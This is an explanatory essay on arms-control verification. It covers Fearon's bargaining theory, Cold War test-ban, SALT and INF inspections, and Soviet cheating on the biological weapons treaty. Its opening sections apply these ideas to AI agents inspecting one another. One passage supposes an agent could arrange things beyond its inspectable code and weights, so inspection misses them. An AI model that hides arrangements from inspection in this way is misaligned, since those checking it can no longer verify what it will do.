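# Verifying intentions: Cold War arms control and mutual inspection of AI agents

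## What rivals can check about each other, and why it matters for conflict

Verification means gathering evidence good enough to judge whether a rival's claim is true. Arms control depends on it, because a government that gives up missiles wants to know that the other side has given up its own. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to check parts of each other's arsenals, but not what the other would do with the weapons it kept. Researchers have since proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that pursue a goal with little human direction, might be better than governments at predicting what a rival will do. One agent could in principle read another's code or learned parameters and use them to predict how it will behave.

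How many conflicts better inspection would prevent depends on what causes them. It ought to help with those that come from ignorance about the other side, but others would break out even if the rivals knew everything about each other.

### Capability, compliance and intention

A capability is something an actor can do, such as launch a certain number of missiles or, for an AI system, perform a certain task. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms, *JP 1-02* (2005), defined it as the ability to carry out a specified course of action, and added that a capability "may or may not be accompanied by an intention".

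Compliance means keeping to the terms of an agreement. The same dictionary defined an arms control inspection as the physical process of determining compliance, so the inspector's official job is to check whether the other government is keeping to the treaty, not what it plans to do next year.

An actor's intention is what it will do with its capabilities in given circumstances. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) described a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies. He added that these are seldom worked-out plans, and that a government may not know how it would act under given conditions. Intentions also differ from wishes, since a government can want a neighbouring province for a century without ever intending to seize it. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of English and Chinese writing on the subject,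 argues for a definition that separates intentions from motives, preferences and goals. An AI agent's intention is the set of actions that its program or network would produce in the circumstances, whether or not it has a purpose in the human sense.

Evidence about a state's capability is weak evidence that it is complying with a treaty. An inspector who counts the missiles at a declared base learns only what is at that base, while the treaty covers the whole country. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2018), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the international non-proliferation system failed to detect Libya's programmes. Compliance is also weak evidence of intention, because a state can start a war with weapons its treaties allow, or keep to an agreement until it withdraws. Violations are ambiguous too, since a government may cheat out of fear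 or to gain an advantage for aggressive aims.

Jervis compared judging another state's intentions to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball held close, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can produce the same image on the retina, and without other clues the viewer cannot tell which it is. He thought such cases were rare in vision but common in international relations, where clues to intentions are mixed with noise and deliberate deception. In his account, Churchill read Nazi Germany correctly in the 1930s and Chamberlain did not, but both men fitted each new fact into a view they already held. Scholars still dispute how governments infer intentions in practice, and Yarhi-Milo compares three rival accounts.

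### Why fight when a deal is cheaper?

The standard theory of why verification matters for war comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational leaders ever fight when a deal reaching the same result would spare both sides the losses of war.

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the probability that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. A will settle for any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will concede any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls the interval between those two points the bargaining range.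 Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

The result needs three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild: there is a true probability of victory, leaders are not risk-seeking, and the parties can divide the prize. Given this result, several familiar explanations of war look incomplete. The lack of a world government explains why nobody steps in to stop a war, but not why two governments would fight when a settlement would be less destructive. The claim that both sides expected to gain from war also seems incomplete, because both could have gained more by settling.

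Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals can fail to reach a deal that both prefer to conflict. One is that a side has private information about its own strength or aims, which the other cannot observe, and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. He also considers prizes that cannot be split, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less persuasive because rivals can usually add money to the deal or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats the indivisible prize as a commitment problem too, since a side that agrees to draw lots may still prefer to fight if it loses.

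### Example 1: a war that inspection could prevent

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. A knows which it is, but B considers the two equally likely. B makes a single offer, and A either takes it or fights.

If A is strong, it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and will refuse anything less. If A is weak, it expects 50 − 10 = 40. B therefore chooses between two offers. If it offers 70, A accepts whether strong or weak, and B keeps 30. If it offers 40, only a weak A accepts. Half the time B keeps 60, and half the time it fights a strong A and gets 20 − 10 = 10, for an average of 35. Since 35 is more than 30, B offers 40, and war breaks out half the time.

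| What B does | B gets if A is weak | B gets if A is strong | B's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | none |
| Offers 40 | 60 | 10 (war) | 35 | one half |
| Verifies A's strength, then offers 40 or 70 | 60 | 30 | 45 | none |

War can occur even when neither side is careless or bloodthirsty, because B faces what Powell calls a risk–return trade-off, in which a more generous offer lowers the risk of war but also lowers what B keeps if A accepts. Verifying A's strength removes this trade-off. B then offers 70 to a strong A and 40 to a weak one, expects to keep 45 on average, and there is no war.

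The improvement of 10 is the average loss that inspection avoids, since war would have destroyed 20 between the two sides half the time. B gets all of the improvement. A strong A ends up with 70 whether it fights or settles, and a weak A gets 40 in either case, so A gains nothing by opening its barracks to inspectors. A weak A may even lose by it. If B thought a strong army 70 per cent likely, the low offer would bring B only 25 on average, so B would make the safer offer of 70. A weak A would then get 30 more than it could win by fighting, and an honest inspection would take that away.

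A cannot convince B that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak A would say the same. Fearon proved a version of this for a similar model, in which the side receiving a demand may first announce how willing it is to fight. As long as the side making the demand does not choose it at random, an announcement that does not itself affect either side's payoffs changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

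He finds the same thing in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk because a government that means to back down will hesitate to mobilise, but mobilisation also brings war closer.

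Sometimes a state wants its rival to know the truth, but revealing it would put the state at a disadvantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have made the concessions over Korea and Manchuria that would have avoided the war. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed it could win, and a convincing explanation of how it planned to do so would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

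The transparency–security trade-off is that access that shows compliance or strength can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. In the example, if inspecting a strong A would show B how to counter its army, and so cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, A's expected payoff from war would fall from 70 to 50, and B would need to offer no more than 50. A strong A would therefore rather refuse inspection and risk B underestimating it.

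Fearon doubted that hidden military strength often starts wars. If it did, leaders who met an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should conclude that their own side was weaker than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis. However, leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. If he is right, verifying what the other side will do when pushed is more valuable than verifying its arsenal, but also harder.

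### Example 2: a war with nothing hidden

Now suppose A and B both know all the relevant facts. They have 100 to divide in each of two periods, and a war in the first period would settle the division in both. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. B would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, because A will have grown by then.

War now gives B 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they stay at peace, A can give B at most 100 in the first period. In the second, A is stronger and B would get only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 by fighting, so A will concede no more than 20. Peace therefore gives B at most 120, so B attacks. This leaves A with 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50.

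Another outcome would be better for A and no worse for B. If A could bind itself to pay 30 in the second period, B would receive 130 in peace, as much as it expects from war, and slightly more than 30 would make B prefer peace. A would keep 70 instead of 50, so it would gladly sign such an agreement today. But B can foresee that by the second period A will have the stronger army and will save 10 by paying only 20.

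Inspection does not help B here. Even if B could read A's mind perfectly, it would find that A sincerely wants the deal now but will break it later, which B already assumed.

Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods and follows the same logic. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects an invasion. He sees some of this in German thinking in 1914, when leaders in Berlin worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, nothing would have made it keep the promise. Similarly, Finland refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. A large advantage to whoever strikes first can have a related effect.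 Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight but cannot trust each other not to shoot from behind.

The speed of the change matters a great deal. If B's chances in the example fell only to 0.5, a stronger A would still have to concede 40 in the second period. Peace would then be worth up to 140 to B, so B would not attack. Powell argues that preventive wars, first-strike wars and wars over strategic territory all involve large, rapid shifts of power. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states trying to build a superintelligent AI, and claims that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds.

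Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too much on explanations of war based on private information. These explanations account poorly for long wars, since after a few years of fighting each side generally knows what the other can do. Yet by a count he takes from Fearon's later work, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. The explanations also give an odd reading of the 1930s. British leaders began the decade unsure of Hitler's aims, and what they learned gradually persuaded them that they could not satisfy him. An accurate view of the other side's intentions was the reason to fight, which is a problem for anyone who expects transparency to produce peace.

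A commitment problem needs a different kind of remedy, one that makes breaking the promise impossible or unprofitable. An outside power might enforce the promise. Fearon mentions that a rising state may also give away some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rival has less to fear. Inspection can support such a deal, since B would want to check that A had given up those sources.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the two mechanisms to artificial general intelligences, hypothetical AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and adds a cause that Fearon's scheme leaves out. Two agents may each commit to a demand before knowing what the other will do, and the demands may turn out to be incompatible. More openness and a greater ability to make binding promises do not solve this problem, and Clifton thinks stronger commitments could make it worse.

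### What there is to inspect in an AI agent

A simple software agent may consist entirely of source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. An agent built on a neural network also has weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network responds. A large model has many billions of weights, and most of the agent's behaviour depends on them. The source code is often a fairly short program that passes information to the network and carries out the network's output. A rule for choosing actions that exists only in the weights is called a neural policy.

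The operator usually also gives the network instructions in ordinary language about its task and its limits. Anyone can read these, but the network may not follow them. An agent's memory consists of the notes and records it keeps from earlier work. Two copies with identical weights can act differently if only one has a record of a broken agreement. Tools are the accounts, programs and machines that an agent can operate, and they mostly determine what it is able to do. An agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it, even if its weights would lead it to try. All of this runs on hardware, which a rival might want to examine to find out whether the software it read is the software in use. Evidence about this, usually cryptographic and produced by the hardware itself, is called attestation.

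Theorists have been drawn to source code, and the worked examples show why. Suppose A in the first example is a short program with the rule "accept any offer of 40 or more, otherwise fight". B reads the rule, offers 40, and avoids a war. In the second example, A's program might contain the line "in period two, pay 30". If A cannot replace the program before period two, B can see that A is bound to pay, which removes the reason for the war.

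A government can publish a doctrine or let foreigners read its war plans, but its ministers will still make the decision when the crisis comes, and they may decide differently. As Jervis noted, they may not know beforehand what they will do. With a program, by contrast, the text that the rival reads determines the decision, even in situations its owner has never considered. The idea of a program equilibrium starts from this property. It is a set of programs that can read each other, in which no player gains by switching to a different program.

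Modern AI systems are poorly suited to mutual inspection. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, observes that early writing on AI safety often imagined minds with compact, elegant designs that a similar mind could read, but progress has come from training ever larger networks whose workings are about as opaque as a brain's. As of 2020, researchers still could not explain most of the behaviour of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, even with a full map of the connections between its 302 neurons. Leskelä also points out that understanding why an agent made one decision is different from predicting what it will do in a particular negotiation. Even if an agent were perfectly legible, it might have arranged something in its surroundings beforehand that inspecting the agent would not reveal. Humans may be better at reading each other than separately trained AI systems are, because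 humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living in groups. However, Leskelä suggests that capable agents might one day rebuild themselves in a more readable form if doing so won them better deals.

An inspection can therefore meet its goals without reducing the danger of conflict. An accurate count of A's army ends the war in the first example but makes no difference in the second, and a rival that reads an AI agent's instructions may have seen very little of what determines the agent's actions. The same three questions apply to missiles and neural networks: what did the inspectors examine, what stayed hidden from them, and which cause of conflict did their findings affect?

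## Missile and nuclear test inspections, 1958–2001: what inspectors could see

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union first bargained over inspections in detail during talks on a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how governments could check such a ban. Tests in the atmosphere were easier to detect because winds carry radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft and ground stations can collect it. An explosion deep underground may release nothing into the air, and its main trace is a tremor that can be mistaken for an earthquake.

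In principle, explosions and earthquakes look different on a seismograph. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the first movement at every station should be away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which gives a push at some stations and a pull at others. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill. But these clues need a clear signal, and a small tremor recorded thousands of kilometres away may barely rise above the background noise, so that the station registers an event without showing which way the ground first moved. American scientists also worked out that a tester could deliberately weaken the signal. Someone would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case.

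The Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying. American officials had a similar worry. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that freer inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also give away more American secrets. In 1959 Moscow did accept on-site inspections in Antarctica, where, as Coe and Vaynman point out, they did not threaten its other military secrets.

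By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Conversations between American and Soviet negotiators had led Khrushchev to believe that two or three would be enough, and he resented the higher demand. The Americans had already come down from about twenty, and any treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the figures of three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and notes that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

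Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs leave 100 events a year unexplained, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose where to go at random. Three visits would have a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 31 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious events, but either quota could only make cheating riskier and could not guarantee detection.

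The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because verifying a ban on them might require on-site inspections, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

### Watching from outside

Satellites let the superpowers put off the question of on-site inspections for a while. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials were also privately uneasy about them, because checking re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry the warheads, might have exposed American designs. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 that limited similar weapons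 and required no on-site inspections. It relied on national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, radars and other equipment that collects evidence from a distance. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to the arrival of good satellite photography. They also mention that Moscow refused a freeze in 1964 partly because it would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. The terms of SALT I are better evidence for their view. Satellites could reliably photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited the launchers and did not limit the missiles, including spares kept in warehouses.

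SALT II, signed in 1979, also restricted new types of missile. Telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its designers during a test flight, was much more useful than photographs of silos for checking how a new missile performed. American listening posts recorded it, and analysts used it to estimate how heavy a load the missile could carry and how many warheads it could release. During the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt more of these signals.

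The SALT II negotiators compromised by allowing encryption except when it impeded verification of the treaty. This early rule against obfuscation was very hard to apply, because to show that a particular encrypted channel mattered, the United States would have had to reveal which channels it could intercept and what it learned from them. It therefore declined to give the Soviet Union a list of the channels that mattered. The Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its limits, and in 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the encryption rule. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 ended most of the argument by banning nearly all encryption of test telemetry, whatever its purpose, and requiring each side to hand over its recordings.

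### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. For the first time, the two governments agreed to regular inspections on each other's territory.

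Under the INF Treaty, each government told the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the treaty as the first to include extensive data exchange and verification of this kind. Teams of ten then visited the declared sites to compare the declarations with what was there. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), there were 130 such sites on the Soviet side, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 on the American side. Escorts from the host country met each team at a designated airport and stayed with it throughout.

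The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) breaks down the first six years of inspections by type. The agency, part of the Pentagon, carried out the American inspections and escorted visiting inspectors.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors did | By the US, to June 1994 | By the USSR and Russia, to June 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the declared numbers at each site | 117 | 34 |
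| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped its work with banned missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Returned to sites on the list | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | Watched the exits of one missile plant | 290 | 279 |

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors, including 654 SS-20s, the mobile missiles that had most worried Western Europe. The United States destroyed 846, and both sides finished in May 1991. The treaty also allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side had used its full allowance of 105 by the date in the table.

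Published totals for the whole thirteen years disagree. International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) prints a speech by Steven Steiner, the American representative on the treaty's commission, who counted 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties, or 851 in all. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued five days before the speech, lists 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side, but the 851 is apparently the total rather than the American share. A Russian general gave 770 and 440 in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). Steiner's American figure is the easiest to reconstruct. The table gives 459 American inspections, excluding continuous monitoring, and the treaty permitted 80 more at short notice before 2001, which makes 539.

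### Thirteen years outside the Votkinsk plant

Destroying the existing missiles would have achieved little if either country had kept making new ones. The Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20s at Votkinsk, a closed city of about 100,000 people near the Urals. The same plant was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors checking for violations therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

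The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* sets out the rules for American inspectors at a Soviet missile plant. Up to 30 of them could live beside the plant, watch its exits day and night and patrol its perimeter, but they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and scan it with approved equipment. Eight times a year they could pick a missile and have the Soviets open its canister to show it. Soviet inspectors had a matching post at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

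The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988. By September the team included 23employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, including engineers, electronic technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, and a few military officers who dealt with the Soviet officials. Inspectors worked twelve-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Off duty they lived on about two and a half acres, which they could leave only with a day's notice and an escort. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one of the first American commanders, Colonel George Connell, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles left the plant each week. The Soviet inspectors at first used a tape measure and a measuring rod to check whether a large cargo exceeded the dimensions of a Pershing II's first stage.

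The most important American instrument was CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the canister wall. It was not ready until January 1990, and Soviet officials still objected to its tape storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. On 1 March a railcar came out of the plant with a missile inside. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to leave it in a building where the Americans could watch it. After eight days, plant officials took it away unscanned and sent out two more. The American commander used his right to have the first canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures,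 and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

For the first twenty months, the Americans could take measurements by hand and choose eight canisters a year to be opened, but they had no X-rays. This probably still deterred cheating. The plant might have shipped one SS-20 unnoticed, but shipping them regularly would have risked the Americans choosing a canister that held one. A few extra SS-20s would have made very little difference to a country with thousands of other nuclear missiles.

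### What a clean inspection proved

An elimination inspection proved that the host had destroyed particular missiles. A clean baseline or short-notice inspection was good evidence that a declared site held no more that day than its owner said. Once the scanner at Votkinsk worked, a clean record there made it very unlikely that SS-20s were leaving through the monitored exits.

Inspectors went only to places connected with the list, so they could miss undeclared stocks. The Department of Defense says in its summary of the treaty that the regime was designed to eliminate "all declared INF systems". In early 1990 it emerged that East Germany had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, which more than a year and a half of inspections had not revealed. American sources told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that transferring the missiles to East German control after the treaty would have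 violated it, and the administration was not satisfied with Moscow's explanation.

INF inspectors could monitor production at only one plant in each country, and their rights ended on 31 May 2001, so they could not check production elsewhere or in later years. Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported that satellites would keep collecting evidence and that monitoring at Votkinsk would continue under START I. Since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, no treaty has given either country the right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

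Russia's clean record up to 2001 did not predict what it would build afterwards. The United States accused Russia of developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the INF Treaty forbade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials gave Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests, and described attempts to disguise the programme. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

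The inspections also did not reveal any plans for using weapons. The treaty let each side keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles it destroyed, and the SS-25s that passed legally through the Votkinsk gate could reach the United States. The inspectors had no access to targeting orders or war plans, and they had no claims about them to check.

The inspections may have reduced the danger of war. Coe and Vaynman note that the Pershing II could threaten the Soviet leadership in Moscow with very little warning, which gave both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. Fearon describes the same problem with two gunslingers, each of whom gains by shooting first. Knowing more about what the other side wanted would not have solved it. Destroying the missiles reduced the advantage of striking first, and neither side would have destroyed its own without seeing the other do the same.

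### A model of the transparency–security trade-off

Arms control deals are rare, which is strange if inspections can support them. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer an agreement that leaves them equally secure with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity to the transparency–security trade-off, and they build a model to show when it prevents a deal. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can show that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect.

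In the model, A monitors and B might arm. In each period, A either starts a conflict (which can mean war or an arms race) or offers B a division of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then try to arm at cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and both sides can see a success. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Admitting monitors raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, because the monitors learn about more than arming.

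A deal gives B better terms in exchange for not arming, and A withdraws those terms if it catches B trying. When A relies on satellites and spies alone, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here δ is the value today of one unit received next period, *S* is what the two sides save by having the deal, *W* is what B gets once it is armed, and *V* is what B gets when A punishes it. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk, and the right-hand side is B's expected gain from an attempt.

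Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in all. Conflict would give A 5 and B 4, and destroy the remaining 1. Once armed, B could secure 9. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten. The condition then becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.25, so A needs to detect about one failed attempt in five. If A's satellites detect only one in ten, B will cheat.

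A therefore asks for inspections. Limited inspections catch 60 per cent of failed attempts, but what the inspectors see also raises A's payoff from conflict to 5.5 and cuts B's to 3.5. Unlimited inspections catch every attempt, but raise A's payoff from conflict to 6 and cut B's to 3. The table shows B's expected payoff from the next period onwards, minus the cost of any attempt to arm, if A offers the most generous terms it would accept.

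| Monitoring | B keeps the deal | B arms in secret | B expels the inspectors and arms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 4.50 | 4.58 | – | No deal |
| Limited inspections | 4.05 | 3.77 | 3.85 | Deal |
| Unlimited inspections | 3.60 | 3.04 | 3.85 | No deal |

Unlimited inspections would catch everything, but they still fail. With them, A could get 6 by attacking, so it will not accept less than 6 in peace, and the 4 left for B is too little to keep it from expelling the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because A cannot bind itself not to exploit what it finds.

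A does not have to know B's intentions for this to work. A can assume that B would arm if it could get away with it, and B will still comply as long as cheating would leave it worse off. This is more hopeful than the usual complaint that inspectors can count missiles but cannot determine intentions, although it applies only to the weapons the deal covers.

### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the Gulf War, on the naval and disarmament talks between the world wars, and on the Cold War.

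Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as a sign that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office in charge of concealing weapons also ran his personal security. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with the regime's security, such as that office and his palaces, and captured recordings show his officials discussing the risk. This is strong evidence that the trade-off between openness and security shaped Iraq's behaviour. It is harder to accept the further claim that the two sides would have avoided the 2003 war without this trade-off. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely,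 and a US government bent on removing Saddam might not have settled for that.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and spies could easily find one under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required visits. France insisted on inspections, while Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and seeing them would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

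The INF Treaty is their main example of a trade-off that became milder. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit plants working on stealth aircraft and radar, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections. When talks resumed, the Americans proposed permanently monitoring a single plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Checking one fact while hiding the rest has since become its own research field, for nuclear warheads and more recently for AI systems.

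The Soviet case fits the model less well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected to inspections of conventional forces because they would expose the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders outvoted him. According to Coe and Vaynman, they had concluded that the generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. The Soviet government now judged the trade-off to be mild, as the model requires, but partly because Gorbachev's civilian leadership had prevailed over the army.

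### Who decides what is adequate?

An older line of research holds that arms control usually fails because of domestic politics. According to Daley's summary of Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, instruments limit what a government can detect, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. American opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made secret testing look easiest and treated any chance of evasion as a reason to reject it. Supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not show which side's standard for acceptable risk was right.

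Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels are a product of the trade-off. If inspections gave away no secrets, both governments could end the argument by accepting whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious senator wanted. Their reply is convincing about sceptics who have a fixed standard and would vote for a treaty that met it, but not about opponents who dislike the treaty itself, because they can raise their standard whenever the monitoring improves.

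The test ban of 1963 supports Gallagher's side of the argument. Fear of spying explains why Moscow would not allow unlimited visits, but having agreed to three, it is unlikely to have believed that four more would be ruinous. Seven visits would also have left Washington far from certain. The disagreement over procedures may have mattered more than the numbers, since a visit could be anything from a brief look at a small area to weeks of drilling. Both governments had accepted inspection in principle, but they still failed to agree.

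The INF Treaty is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, knowing that Soviet inspectors would live in Utah and that American inspectors would never see inside the Votkinsk plant. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed the treaty from the start, later used the late arrival of CargoScan as proof that peace was not verifiable, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

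## The Soviet biological weapons programme: deception under a treaty without inspections

### A ban and an expansion

In 1972 the superpowers agreed to ban biological weapons, which use living organisms or their toxins to cause disease, but the treaty provided for no inspections. The INF Treaty, which put American inspectors outside the gates at Votkinsk, came fifteen years later.

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft.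 The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It allowed research on defences against disease and biological attack.

The Soviet programme began in 1928. Leitenberg places the decision to expand it massively at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971. On either date, the Soviet government had already decided to expand the programme when it signed the treaty, so it did not sign in good faith.

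Zilinskas traces the expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern biology and seems to have found it easier to get for weapons than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, wanted to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Many Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had really stopped, which helped both men. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a team of four to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work continued. One theory, which a tour of former weapons laboratories could not disprove, was that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

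American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing secret US programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the reports did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers he cites never mention the reports, but those papers start in 1986, so the omission is weak evidence about 1971.

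### Biopreparat

The expanded programme had four main parts, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by a new organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the history he wrote with Zilinskas, puts the number of people involved at 65,000.

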